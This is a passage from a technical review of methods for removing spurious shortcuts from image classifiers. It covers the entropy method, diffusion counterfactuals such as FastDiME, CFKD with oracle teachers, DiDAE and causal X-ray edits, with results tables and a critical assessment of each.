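Müller and colleagues could find the best edit budget for their lens only because they had images without the shortcut. Duboudin and colleagues set ε without such images by watching how the entropy loss changes during training. The loss should rise continuously and as slowly as possible, and training is complete when it stops rising.

Duboudin and colleagues call this quantity "entropy" and warn against letting it diminish, but they must be plotting the uniform-target loss, which falls here as the true entropy rises. A rising loss therefore means the classifier is becoming more confident about the edited images, presumably because it is learning to recognise their content. A loss that falls towards its minimum of 2.30 means the predictions are becoming uniform. The decoder is then erasing patterns faster than the classifier can learn new ones,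 and content is being destroyed.

A rising loss does not prove that the edit worked. If ε is too low and the patch stays in the image, the classifier is also confident, so the loss rises quickly. This is presumably why Duboudin and colleagues look for the slowest rise. This criterion selects the strongest edit from which the classifier can still learn something, but it could be learning from a faint trace of the shortcut. Because the loss measures confidence rather than accuracy, it would also rise if the classifier merely memorised the edited images.

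The rule gives no number for how slow the rise should be, and Duboudin and colleagues do not publish the curves or compare the chosen weight with the one that gives the best test accuracy. The rule led to a weight that worked on the three datasets, but how reliably it would do so for someone else is unknown. Looking at a sample of the edited images is a sensible second check, because it would reveal both the brown square and a missing object.

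### When counterexamples exist

Duboudin and colleagues also tested the small network on versions of the datasets with a few counterexamples. They chose the shortcut at random for 1% of the training images. About a tenth of these got their own class's shortcut by chance, so roughly 0.9% of the training images were counterexamples.

| Method | Coloured digits | Coloured patch | Placed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
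| Ordinary training | 65.9 ± 4.6% | 18.1 ± 3.8% | 27.1 ± 2.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 94.8 ± 0.8% | 37.7 ± 0.2% | 40.4 ± 1.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 94.1 ± 0.1% | 30.5 ± 0.7% | 40.7 ± 0.5% |
| Code swapping (Lee and colleagues) | 98.2 ± 0.2% | 67.6 ± 0.6% | 69.4 ± 0.7% |
| Entropy method | 97.6 ± 0.1% | 68.9 ± 0.2% | 64.7 ± 0.3% |

Without counterexamples, code swapping scored between 10% and 15% on all three test sets. With 1% counterexamples, it matched the entropy method on the first two and beat it by 4.7 points on the placed patch. On these results, someone with even a few counterexamples has little reason to prefer the entropy method.

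Code swapping had a lower validation accuracy on the placed patch, at 86.5% against 95.9%. Duboudin and colleagues count this as a drawback. It is a drawback if the patch is a valid cue, but if the patch is spurious, the lower score may only mean that the classifier relies on it less.

The entropy method gained nothing from the counterexamples. Its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 64.7% on the placed patch and changed by less than a percentage point on the other two. This may be because its first classifier starts to learn the counterexamples, so the classifier's features no longer describe the shortcut alone. *Diffusing DeBias* addresses this problem in other methods by training the biased classifier only on synthetic images that follow the shortcut. In a dataset without counterexamples, all the training images already follow the shortcut.

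### Wrong labels

Learning from Failure did badly on coloured digits with 1% random labels because its training collapsed after a few steps and did not recover. On the same test, the entropy method scored 99.0% and code swapping 99.1%, about the same as ordinary training.

These scores are about as high as possible. Some test labels are random too, and a random label is right one time in ten, so about 0.9% of the test labels are wrong and even a perfect classifier would score around 99.1%. However, a classifier could reach that score using colour alone, because the test digits have their usual colours. The result therefore shows that a few wrong labels do not make the entropy method collapse, but testing whether the classifier still learns shape when some labels are wrong would require test digits in a neutral colour.

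### Photographs of actions

The most realistic test used Biased Action Recognition (BAR), a set of photographs of six actions that Kim and colleagues had earlier used to test BiaSwap. Most of the training photographs show an action in its typical setting, such as throwing on a green baseball field, while most of the test photographs show the same actions in unusual places. Duboudin and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on about 1,700 photographs, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels.

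| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.5 ± 0.6% | 49.1 ± 1.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 97.3 ± 0.8% | 50.2 ± 2.9% |
| Code swapping | 98.3 ± 0.8% | 53.6 ± 2.7% |
| Learning from Failure | 97.4 ± 0.3% | 54.3 ± 2.3% |
| Entropy method | 97.1 ± 0.8% | 54.4 ± 1.1% |

The gain of 5.3 points over ordinary training is probably real, because it is large compared with the spread between runs. The leads of 0.1 points over Learning from Failure and 0.8 over code swapping are too small to be meaningful. Duboudin (2022), in *Thesis of Thomas Duboudin*, says the result confirms that the method is effective on a realistic benchmark. That is fair as a comparison with ordinary training, but the entropy method did no better than simpler methods, and its classifier still got nearly half of the test photographs wrong.

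BAR also does not test the method's main claim, that it needs no counterexamples, because activity and background usually but not always match in the training photographs. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a version in which 5% of the training photographs are counterexamples. Results on BAR also depend heavily on the set-up. In that paper, ordinary training reached 35.3%, Learning from Failure 37.7% and code swapping 59.1%. Code swapping gained almost 24 points over ordinary training in those tests, but only 4.5 in the tests by Duboudin and colleagues.

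In the published samples of edited photographs, almost all bright colours are gone except blue. Duboudin and colleagues explain that diving, pole vaulting and fishing photographs all contain a lot of blue, so blue does not point to any one class. They conclude that the classifier relied heavily on colour. The edit therefore removed colours that predicted an activity, whether or not they belonged to the background. It could also have removed useful colour from the people or their equipment, but nobody can measure this loss because BAR has no shortcut-free version.

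### How strong shortcuts are in real datasets

Duboudin and colleagues argue that one cannot count on finding counterexamples, particularly in synthetic datasets, which often show little variety. There seems to be no survey of how often real datasets lack counterexamples entirely. Kuang and colleagues come closest, by measuring how strongly particular features predict the label in several datasets.

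Their measure compares the label frequencies in the whole dataset, P(y), with those among images that have a feature a:

magnitude(a) = KL(P(y) ‖ P(y | a)).

With ten equally common classes, this equals the uniform-target loss minus ln 10. If half of all red digits are 3s and the rest are spread evenly, the magnitude of "red" is 0.37. If 98% are 3s, it is 3.2. If every red digit is a 3, it is infinite, because the other nine digits then have zero probability. The magnitude is also infinite for the datasets of Duboudin and colleagues.

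Kuang and colleagues then defined prevalence as the share of examples with at least one feature whose magnitude exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.1. A colour would reach that threshold if about 28% of the digits in that colour belonged to one class, instead of 10%. The prevalence was 1 in the usual benchmarks, but only 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO and 0.15 for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a table of scores from a program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. The pairing of heavy make-up with gender in CelebA was an exception and looked much like the benchmarks.

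A rare feature cannot act as a shortcut for a whole dataset. Suppose that half of the photographs in a dataset show a man, 2% show a skateboard, and every photograph with a skateboard shows a man. Among the other 98%, the share showing a man is (0.50 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 49%, so the absence of a skateboard barely helps to predict whether the person is a man. Kuang and colleagues prove a general version of this for two classes and a feature with two values. Both values can be strongly biased only if the feature is about as common as the class it goes with, and both are present in about half of the examples.

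They consider these conditions unrealistic, but their evidence comes from a few datasets and from attributes that were already labelled. The conditions hold when each class comes from a different source, as when one hospital supplies all the X-rays of healthy patients and another supplies all those of sick patients. Any trace of the hospital then matches the class in every image. A method that needs no counterexamples is most plausibly useful for datasets like these.

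Debiasing methods can lower accuracy on datasets that have no spurious correlation to remove. Kuang and colleagues trained several methods on digits with coloured backgrounds where colour and digit were unrelated. Ordinary training reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for Learning from Failure and 75.2% for code swapping. With no easy shortcut, the biased classifier learns the digits themselves, and the images it gets right then receive little weight.

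They reduced this damage by shuffling patches of each image before passing it to the biased classifier. Shuffling destroys shape but keeps colour, and it raised Learning from Failure to 93.2% and code swapping to 92.2%. However, it requires someone to specify that shape is the content.

The entropy method could have a similar problem, because its first classifier would learn the digits and the method would then treat their shape as the shortcut. Training on the original images as well should limit the damage. Duboudin and colleagues do not report how the method performs on data without a shortcut, so someone who is unsure whether a dataset has one cannot tell from their results how much the method might reduce performance.

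### Related results and later work

The entropy method appears to have no published replication. The best independent evidence comes from a different method for the same problem. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Jung, Shim and colleagues, 2021) uses StarGAN, a network that translates images from one class to another and is trained against a classifier that predicts whether the translated image belongs to the target class. On coloured digits, that classifier learns to classify by colour, so the easiest way to get a red 3 classified as a 7 is to make it green.

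Jung and colleagues checked this with two further classifiers, one for colour and one for shape, both trained on unbiased digits. As StarGAN trained, the colour classifier soon classified most of the translated images as having the target class's colour, while the shape classifier classified fewer and fewer of them as the target digit. The network was therefore changing colour and leaving the digit largely unchanged. The difference was smaller on faces, where gender was the shortcut for age.

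They then train a new classifier on the original and translated images, using the original label for both. They add a loss that encourages the two versions of an image to have similar features. The table shows their results without any counterexamples.

| Method | Coloured digits | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.5% | 16.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 13.2% | 15.9% |
| Code swapping | 11.7% | 18.8% |
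| StarGAN images | 96.2% | 28.4% |

The digit results support two of Duboudin and colleagues' findings: methods that depend on counterexamples fail without them, and edited images can recover the shape. The result is much weaker on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the shortcut covers the whole photograph. Duboudin and colleagues never tested their method on this kind of shortcut. Counterexamples helped considerably there. When 1% of the images were counterexamples, StarGAN images alone gave 33.3%, and combining them with Learning from Failure gave 43.8%.

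Duboudin's research soon moved away from edited images. In *Learning Less Generalizable Patterns with an Asymmetrically Trained Double Classifier*, Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2022) try to make a network learn more varied patterns during training so that it can adapt better to new data when in use. The newest entry on his publication list at LIRIS, his former laboratory (*Thomas Duboudin*), is a 2026 report on a diffusion model for images of tissue samples.

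*Lose Your Self (LoYS)* (2026) keeps the idea of an adversarial entropy loss but does not edit images. It trains a small auxiliary classifier to copy the predictions of a biased model, then uses an entropy loss against that classifier to discourage the main model from learning the same cues. This removes the need to train an image generator, but it also means there are no edited images in which a person could spot a brown square or a missing object.

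*BiasEdit* keeps the images but replaces the specially trained decoder with existing models that edit images from written instructions. It reports better results than earlier methods, even when every training image follows the shortcut. Unlike the entropy method, it requires a description of the shortcut in words before editing.

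## Diffusion counterfactuals and the checks on whether the class survived the edit

The entropy method trains its own decoder, which blurs and recolours the images it edits. Diffusion models, which DiffInject used to make hybrids, can produce much more realistic images. But a realistic edit may still change the wrong thing. A chest X-ray with the pacemaker removed can look natural even if the edit also shrank the enlarged heart that the classifier was supposed to detect.

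### Adding noise and steering it back

To edit an existing image, a program first adds enough noise to hide the details but not the layout:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε.

Here x_0 is the original image, ε is random noise, and a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. At a_t = 0.64, the result is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps. At each step, a classifier's gradient pushes the image towards a chosen answer, such as "no pacemaker", while other terms penalise differences from the original. Denoising also pulls the image towards the kind of images the diffusion model was trained on, so the result is less likely to be an adversarial example than if the gradient were used alone.

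Classifiers cannot read very noisy images, so the program needs a clean version at every step. An earlier method, DiME, gets one by running the whole remaining denoising process each time, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the work. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, use a one-step estimate instead:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t,

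where ε̂ is the model's guess at the noise. This estimate approximates the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, so it is blurry at first but cheap. Their method, FastDiME, edited 1,000 faces in 46 minutes, compared with just over 12 hours for DiME.

### Removing a pacemaker

FastDiME can test whether a diagnostic classifier relies on a suspected shortcut. A separate classifier, trained to recognise the shortcut, guides the edit. The diagnostic classifier is then run on the original and edited images.

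The program also builds a mask as it edits. Halfway through the denoising, when the estimate is no longer too blurry, it starts comparing the estimate with the original. Pixels that differ by more than a threshold form the mask M, which the program widens slightly. It then combines two noisy images:

x_t = M · edited image + (1 − M) · original image with the same amount of noise.

Suppose removing a pacemaker changes its pixels by 0.4 and those of the nearby ribs by 0.03. A threshold of 0.15 keeps the change to the pacemaker and restores the ribs. Nobody has to draw the mask by hand, and it can change from step to step. But like the adversarial lenses, this method assumes that the shortcut is confined to a small area, and it does not protect any sign of disease inside that area.

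Weng and colleagues tested four pairs of label and shortcut. For each pair, they trained classifiers on three datasets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the positive label also had the shortcut. They then added or removed the shortcut in a balanced test set. The table shows the average absolute change in the predicted probability.

| Label and shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
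| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The changes grow with the bias, as expected, but they do not fall to zero at 50%, where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. For the pacemakers, the average signed change at 50% was only 0.01 to 0.02, so the edits raised individual predictions about as much as they lowered them. An absolute change of 0.12 is therefore not evidence of a shortcut by itself.

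With the most biased classifier, adding a chest drain raised the predicted probability of a collapsed lung by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, possibly because many drains survived the edit. FastDiME's edits changed the drain classifier's confidence by an average of 0.22, compared with 0.76 for the pacemaker classifier. Incomplete removal makes a diagnostic classifier look less dependent on the shortcut than it is.

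Weng and colleagues suggest adding such images to the training set but do not test this.

### How an edit can erase signs of disease

Suppose 90% of patients with pacemakers have enlarged hearts, compared with 20% of those without. A pacemaker classifier trained on these X-rays can lower its loss by also using heart size. If it does, its gradient pushes the edit towards a smaller heart as well as no pacemaker. The diffusion model can make this worse, because in its training images most chests without a pacemaker have a heart of normal size. The edited X-ray keeps the label "enlarged heart" but may no longer show one.

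To avoid this, Weng and colleagues train the medical shortcut classifiers only on images of diseased patients. If every heart in the training set is enlarged, the classifier can't use an enlarged heart to predict whether there is a pacemaker. The diffusion model can still associate enlarged hearts with pacemakers, and the mask limits unwanted changes only outside the edited area. They list the problem as unsolved, and some of their edits to faces changed more than the smile.

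Most of Weng and colleagues' failed edits instead happened because the steering classifier stops guiding the edit once its own prediction flips, and a change that is meaningless to a person can flip it. They suggest steering with a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes.

### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), by Bender and colleagues, uses the classifier being repaired to guide the edits, so nobody has to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. For each training image, CFKD picks a wrong class and edits the image until the classifier predicts that class. If the classifier relies on a copyright tag to detect smiles, the easiest edit is to change the tag and leave the mouth alone.

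A teacher then compares the two images and decides whether the real class has changed. If it has not, the edited image goes into the training set with its old label. The classifier trains again on the larger set, and the cycle can repeat.

The paper's text and its printed algorithm differ on what happens to the other edited images. In the text, an image whose class has really changed also joins the training set, with the new label. The algorithm adds only images whose class has not changed, and two follow-up papers from 2026 do the same.

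The difference matters when an edit changes the class and the shortcut together. Suppose smiling faces usually carry the tag, and the program turns a smiling face with a tag into a serious face without one. Adding this image with the label "serious" reinforces the link between smiling and the tag. If only the mouth has changed, the result is a serious face with a tag, and discarding it loses a useful counterexample.

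### Human, oracle and mask-based teachers

A human teacher sees the original and edited images side by side and accepts or rejects the edit. People cannot easily judge thousands of images, so most of the experiments use an *oracle*, a second classifier trained on a larger dataset without the spurious correlation. The oracle rejects an edit if it disagrees with the first classifier about the edited image's class.

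The third teacher uses a mask that is 1 where the image contains task-relevant content and −1 everywhere else. It multiplies the size of the change at each pixel by the mask and adds the results. If an edit changes 30 background pixels by 0.5 and 10 object pixels by 0.6, the total is 6 − 15 = −9, so the edit mostly changed the background and the old label should still apply. Because this teacher doesn't check what the change depicts, it would accept an edit that merely smudged the object as a real change of class.

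Bender and colleagues compared the teachers on a synthetic dataset called Square, where the classifier must judge the brightness of a small square and can use the background's brightness as a shortcut. All three teachers improved the classifier, and the oracle improved it most. A control teacher that accepted or rejected edits at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from having more images. The random teacher is a poor test of this because it also adds wrong labels. Under the printed algorithm, every added image keeps its old label, which is correct whenever the edit changed only the background. The collapse with the random teacher is easier to explain if they ran a different version, in which accepted images also entered the training set with new labels.

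### Feedback accuracy

Ordinary validation accuracy rewards the shortcut, so it cannot show when to stop. Duboudin and colleagues watched the loss curve instead. Bender and colleagues use *feedback accuracy*,

feedback accuracy = accepted edits / all edits,

measured on edited validation images. If the program changes the classifier's answer on 200 images and the teacher finds that the real class has changed in 150 of them, the feedback accuracy is 75%. A classifier that relies only on the copyright tag should score close to zero, because the edits change the tag and leave the expression alone.

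A high score does not prove that the shortcut is gone. If every edit changes both the mouth and the tag, the teacher accepts them all, even though the classifier may still depend on the tag. A generator that has learned to link the two features tends to produce such edits.

### Results on five datasets

Bender and colleagues report average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and shortcut. A classifier that uses only the shortcut gets two groups right and two wrong, so it scores 50%. Besides Square, they use two tasks with CelebA faces: recognising smiles, with a copyright tag as the shortcut, and recognising blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. They also use Camelyon17, which contains tissue images in which the hospital is a shortcut for cancer. The training sets for these four datasets had 1,000 images and a correlation parameter of 0.96.

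The fifth dataset comes from a test of whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats' offspring. Follicles are the structures that hold egg cells, and the classifier has to tell early ones from growing ones. It should use the arrangement of the surrounding cells, but growing follicles are also usually larger. Of the 1,507 images, 155 show large early follicles and 117 show small growing ones, so 18% are counterexamples to the size pattern.

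| Dataset | Original classifier | DiffAug | GroupDRO | Deep Feature Reweighting | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 54.9% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 63.1% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
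| Follicles | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

GroupDRO trains the classifier to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. P-ClArC finds the direction in the classifier's features that represents the shortcut and removes it, while RR-ClArC penalises the classifier for responding to that direction. DiffAug alters images with the same diffusion model as CFKD but without steering, so it is a better control than the random teacher for the effect of extra images. DiffAug accounts for 12 of the 28 points gained on smiles and for little or none of the gain elsewhere.

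Bender and colleagues point out that the competing methods had perfect group labels and CFKD had none. But CFKD's teacher was usually the oracle, a classifier trained on data without the correlation, and anyone who had such a classifier could use it instead of the repaired one. A human teacher is more realistic, but the human judged only the Square images. The table therefore shows how well CFKD works when the teacher's answers are reliable, but not how well people would judge tissue images.

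CFKD also worked on Square and on the smiles when every training image had the usual pairing. The two competing methods in that test could not handle this case. CFKD even improved classifiers trained without any correlation. Bender and colleagues attribute this improvement to unknown shortcuts, though the oracle's extra training data could also explain it.

The results depend heavily on the program that makes the edits. Bender and colleagues use SCE, which builds on an earlier editor called ACE and favours small and varied changes. With ACE, accuracy on the smiles was almost the same as with SCE, at 79.4%, but accuracy on Square and Camelyon17 did not improve. With FastDiME, accuracy reached 88.1% on Square but fell to 50.8% on Camelyon17. ACE succeeded on the only small shortcut of the three. The background in Square and the staining and scanner differences between hospitals affect much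 more of the image.

CFKD helped less with a pretrained network. On Camelyon17, it raised the score of a linear classifier using features from UNI, a model trained on tissue images, from 70.6% to 75.2%.

### A second comparison by two of the same researchers

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, reimplemented five of these methods: CFKD, the two ClArC methods, GroupDRO and Deep Feature Reweighting. They chose hard conditions, with little data and a strong correlation that was also present in the validation set. Each dataset had two versions, one with the shortcut distributed symmetrically between the classes and one with it distributed asymmetrically.

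Every method that needs group labels was run twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy clusters images by a trained classifier's heat maps, in the hope that each cluster reflects a different cue. It worked poorly with complex features and very rare groups.

CFKD gave the most consistent improvements, and explanation-based methods generally did better than GroupDRO and Deep Feature Reweighting. Delzer and Bender also found that the validation sets had too few counterexamples for reliably choosing a method's settings. Bender helped introduce CFKD in 2023, and both worked on the 2025 paper with the five datasets, so their study is not independent confirmation.

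### Editing one concept at a time

SCE takes about 50 seconds per image, and CFKD may need thousands of images. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, replace the gradient search with a single calculation. Their disentangled diffusion autoencoder, DiDAE, uses a frozen pretrained network such as CLIP to turn the image into a vector z. A dictionary lists directions v_k in the same space, ideally one for each concept, such as hair colour. The edit is

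z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) · v_k,

where c_k measures how strongly the image shows concept k, and c′_k is the lowest or highest value found in a validation set. A diffusion model then draws the new image from z′ and a noise code of the original, which preserves details such as pose and layout.

To find edits that change a classifier's answer, DiDAE approximates the classifier with a linear score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. Suppose an image scores 1.2 and each unit of a concept adds 0.8. The concept must fall by 1.5 for the score to reach zero, the boundary between the classes. The edit moves the concept to its lowest value in the validation set. If the concept starts at 0.4 and that lowest value is −1.5, the edit lowers it by 1.9 and the score becomes −0.32. If the lowest value were −0.5, the edit would lower the concept by only 0.9 and the score would stay positive.

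DiDAE made 47.8 edited images per second on Square, about 2,400 times as many as SCE. On Camelyon17, it was only about 17 times as fast as SCE. The table compares how well the edits repaired a classifier through CFKD, measured by *gain*, the share of the gap to 100% average group accuracy that the repair closed. For example, a rise from 51.1% to 94.5% is a gain of 88.8%.

| Editor | Square | Blond hair | Camelyon17 |
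|---|---|---|---|
| FastDiME | 66.3 ± 7.4% | 13.1 ± 3.2% | 15.3 ± 3.1% |
| SCE | 90.6 ± 1.0% | 23.4% | 22.2% |
| DiDAE | 77.0 ± 2.2% | 35.5 ± 2.3% | 35.0 ± 10.0% |

The SCE figures for blond hair and Camelyon17 come from single runs. The teacher was again an oracle. For Square and blond hair, the dictionary also came from labelled attributes, including the shortcut, so these results do not show how the method performs when the shortcut is unknown. On Square, a dictionary made without labels did almost as well, scoring 78.2% against 79.2% for the labelled one in the same run, but this comparison does not cover faces.

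Part of the improvement on faces may come from preserving the original image better. In an earlier version of the method, described in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), the gain on blond hair was only 20.4%, slightly below SCE's. Bender and Morik suspected that converting images to noise and back smoothed away detail. The later version stores enough information to reproduce an unedited image exactly, and keeps each edit within the range of values seen in real images.

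Because each edit belongs to one direction, a teacher can judge each direction once instead of every image. For 4 directions, 3 classifiers and 200 images per direction, this replaces 2,400 decisions with 4. On Square, this did not reduce the gain, which was 80.1%. On blond hair, the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9% because the directions mixed several attributes and one decision accepted or rejected all the images along a direction.

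DiDAE can also search a dictionary for directions that a classifier relies on. When Bender and colleagues planted a water jet as a shortcut for fireboats, the search ranked it first. An edit counts only if it changes the real classifier's answer and if re-encoding the new image with CLIP shows that the intended concept changed in the right direction. This check removed many false positives. One direction appeared to flip 309 images according to the linear score, but only 4 of them passed the check.

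On ordinary ImageNet photographs of railway cars, the search found a previously unreported shortcut, a view down the tracks. Repairing it raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. However, only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars in the test had tracks, and classifying one more of those freight cars correctly would raise the average by 0.9 points. The shortcut may be real, but this test is too small to establish that the repair worked.

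One could also delete the shortcut's direction from the features without making any images. On a linear classifier, this gave gains of 53.4% on Square and 22.6% on blond hair, compared with 84.7% and 70.6% for CFKD. Bender and Morik suggest that pretrained networks store the same information in several directions, so deleting one leaves the others. They add that deletion discards useful information if the shortcut's direction overlaps with the class, as in Kumar and colleagues' example of profession and gender.

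### Rebalancing sex and disease in chest X-rays

An oracle adds knowledge from unbiased data. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) tests a generator trained only on the biased images. The generator is a variational autoencoder, not a diffusion model, but the same problem applies. It encodes an X-ray and redraws it with chosen values for variables such as age, sex and disease.

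The task is to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with the patient's sex as the shortcut. At a bias level of 0.9, 90% of the men in the training set are healthy and 90% of the women have an effusion. The generator makes one synthetic image for each training image, so that the synthetic set has these proportions reversed, and a classifier trains on both sets.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared three ways of changing the disease. The first changes only the disease. The second also changes whatever is statistically associated with the disease, so a patient who becomes healthy also tends to become younger. The third follows an assumed causal graph, in which age affects effusion and both affect lung volume, so removing the effusion changes the lung volume but not the age.

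The table gives the area under the ROC curve on unbiased test images.

| Labels available | Bias level | No added images | Disease only | Associated variables | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 91.4% | 91.2% | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| 100% | 0.8 | 86.4% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 85.1% | 84.3% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| 100% | 0.95 | 81.8% | 82.6% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 85.7% | 87.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |
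| 10% | 0.8 | 81.5% | 81.6% | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 78.7% | 80.3% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 75.5% | 75.8% | 79.6% | 79.7% |

Ibrahim and colleagues write that synthetic images help at every bias level, but in a few cases the images lowered the score slightly. The gains are also modest. At a bias level of 0.95 with all labels, bias had lowered the classifier's score by 9.6 points, and the best set of edited images recovered 2.5 of them.

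At a bias level of 1, where every man in the training set is healthy and every woman has an effusion, the classifier scored 50.3%, about the same as guessing. Ibrahim and colleagues also generated entirely new X-rays instead of editing existing ones, but adding these raised the score only to between 51.1% and 51.8%. The generator's training data included no men with effusions, so it couldn't learn from that data which features belonged to the disease and which to the patient's sex. CFKD did better on fully biased data, but in those tests the tag or background was easy to separate from the content, and the teacher could supply the right answer.

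The edits also changed variables they should have left alone. In the assumed graph, lung volume does not affect effusion, so editing lung volume should not change the disease. According to a separate classifier, the effusion label flipped in about 31% of these edits even with the causal graph, and in 56% when the generator also changed associated variables. The classifier may use lung volume as a sign of effusion, in which case some of the apparent flips are classification errors.

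When Ibrahim and colleagues tested the classifiers on MIMIC, a separate collection of chest X-rays, training with the causal edits raised the area under the curve from 87.3% to 89.7%. It also narrowed the performance gap between age groups from 8.7 to 6.7 points, while training with edits that changed associated variables narrowed it only to 7.7. Those edits had made healthy patients look younger and sick patients look older, which strengthened the existing link between age and disease.

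A causal graph helps only if it is correct. When Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately reversed the graph's arrows for coloured digits, the causal edits did about as badly as the worse of the other two methods.

### Correcting the generator

Another possible remedy is to correct the generator before it makes any images. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target*, do this by giving rare combinations more weight. For an image with a given label and attribute, the weight is

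w = P(label) / P(label | attribute).

Suppose half of all patients have an effusion, but only 5% of the men do. A man with an effusion gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, and a man without one gets 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53. The two groups of men then have equal total weight, and the patient's sex no longer predicts effusion.

To avoid training a new model from scratch, Sakurai and Yamanishi fine-tune an existing one. A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise ε in an image. They replace this target with

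ε̂ + η · w · (ε − ε̂),

where ε̂ is the existing model's prediction and η sets the size of the correction. With η = 0.1, the target for a man with an effusion is the true noise, because η · w = 1. For a healthy man, the target moves only about 5% of the way from the old prediction to the true noise. They prove that, with unlimited data and perfect fitting, this cannot increase the model's error on balanced data as long as η is below 2 divided by the largest weight, which is 0.2 here.

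The method needs a label for the attribute, and every combination of attribute and class must occur in the training data. If no man has an effusion, the denominator is zero and the weight can't be computed. If only a few do, the weight of 10 counts those same images more heavily without adding new ones. Reweighting a classifier's training set had the same weakness. The tests on real data used law-school records and online comments, so they do not show whether the correction would preserve signs of disease in an edited X-ray.

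### Checks on an edited set

None of these methods guarantees that the class survives, so edited images need to be checked before they are used for training. A second classifier can test whether each edited image still shows its labelled class. It must be trained on data without the shortcut, because a classifier that relies on colour would misclassify a correctly edited green 3. Jung and colleagues had such classifiers for their digits, but few are available for real datasets. The classifier's accuracy on unedited images provides a baseline. If it scores 95% on the originals and 85% on the edits, damaged content may explain some or all of the 10-point drop, though the edits' unfamiliar look could also contribute.

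A good score does not prove that the content is intact. In Alavi's tests, CLIP accepted most of the edits that had destroyed the animal. Bender and colleagues found that SCE changed the classifier's prediction on 96.5% of the faces and that a second classifier agreed with the new label, but many of those edits were masks and textures that no longer looked like a face. The same meaningless pattern can fool several networks, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. A classifier can also recognise a dog whose eyes are missing, so a correct prediction does not show that the whole animal survived the edit.

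A new classifier can test whether the edit removed the shortcut. It is trained on some of the edited images to predict the shortcut's original value, then tested on others. It would detect, for example, a brown square that still marks the position of the original red one. If the shortcut had two equally common values and is now gone, accuracy should be close to 50%. The classifier that steered the edit is a poor choice for this test, because the program has already searched for changes that change its output. The test covers only the shortcut it was built for, so it may miss a second shortcut or one that the edit introduced, such as the outline of a filled hole.

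People can spot a missing object or an implausible face without any training data. They cannot see faint tints or JPEG traces, and only a specialist could tell whether an edit has removed a subtle sign of disease from an X-ray. A small sample can also miss rare faults. If 3% of the edited images were damaged, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The sample has to be random and include edits that failed, and the reviewers should not know which method made each image. Bender and colleagues list a blinded study of this kind as future work. In their ImageNet tests, the first author acted as the teacher.

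The most direct test of the whole procedure is to train a classifier on the edited set and measure its accuracy on real, unedited images in which the shortcut does not predict the class. The test can miss damaged images, because the classifier may learn enough from the intact ones, and a low score does not show whether the edits removed too little or too much. Accuracy for each group is more informative than the average, because groups at 100%, 100%, 60% and 60% have the same mean as four groups at 80%.

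Small groups also make the result uncertain. With 50 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points. Balancing the test images for one shortcut does not balance them for others that nobody has noticed. In a hospital dataset balanced for the patient's sex, the scanner used may still correlate with the disease.
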